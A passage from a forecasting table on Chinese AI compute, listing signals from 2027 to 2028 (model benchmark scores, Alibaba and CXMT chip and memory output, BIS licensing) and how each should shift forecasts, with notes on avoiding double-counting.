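| Mid-July to mid-December 2027 | Moonshot falls below its trend while DeepSeek stays on its own | Up, with more of the increase due to the rule |
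| 31 December 2027 | The best Chinese model scores above 177 | Down for 2028 |
| 31 December 2027 | The best Chinese model scores below 170 | Up for 2028 |
| During 2028 | Alibaba's cloud growth returns to 50% on its own T-Head chips | Down for 2029 and 2030 |
| End of 2028 | CXMT devotes close to 100,000 wafers a month to high-bandwidth memory | Down for 2030, towards Rhodium's fast-growth ratios |
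| End of 2028 | CXMT is still far below that level | Up for 2030, towards a ratio of 17 under strict enforcement |

Several rows may reflect the same event. For example, if BIS licenses most rentals, Moonshot will probably also stay on its trend, so a forecaster who subtracted a month for each row would count the licensing decision twice.

A strong model trained on Chinese chips in 2027 should lower the forecast for 2030 only if its developer could buy many more of the same chips. That is unlikely if the chips' memory came from old stockpiles.
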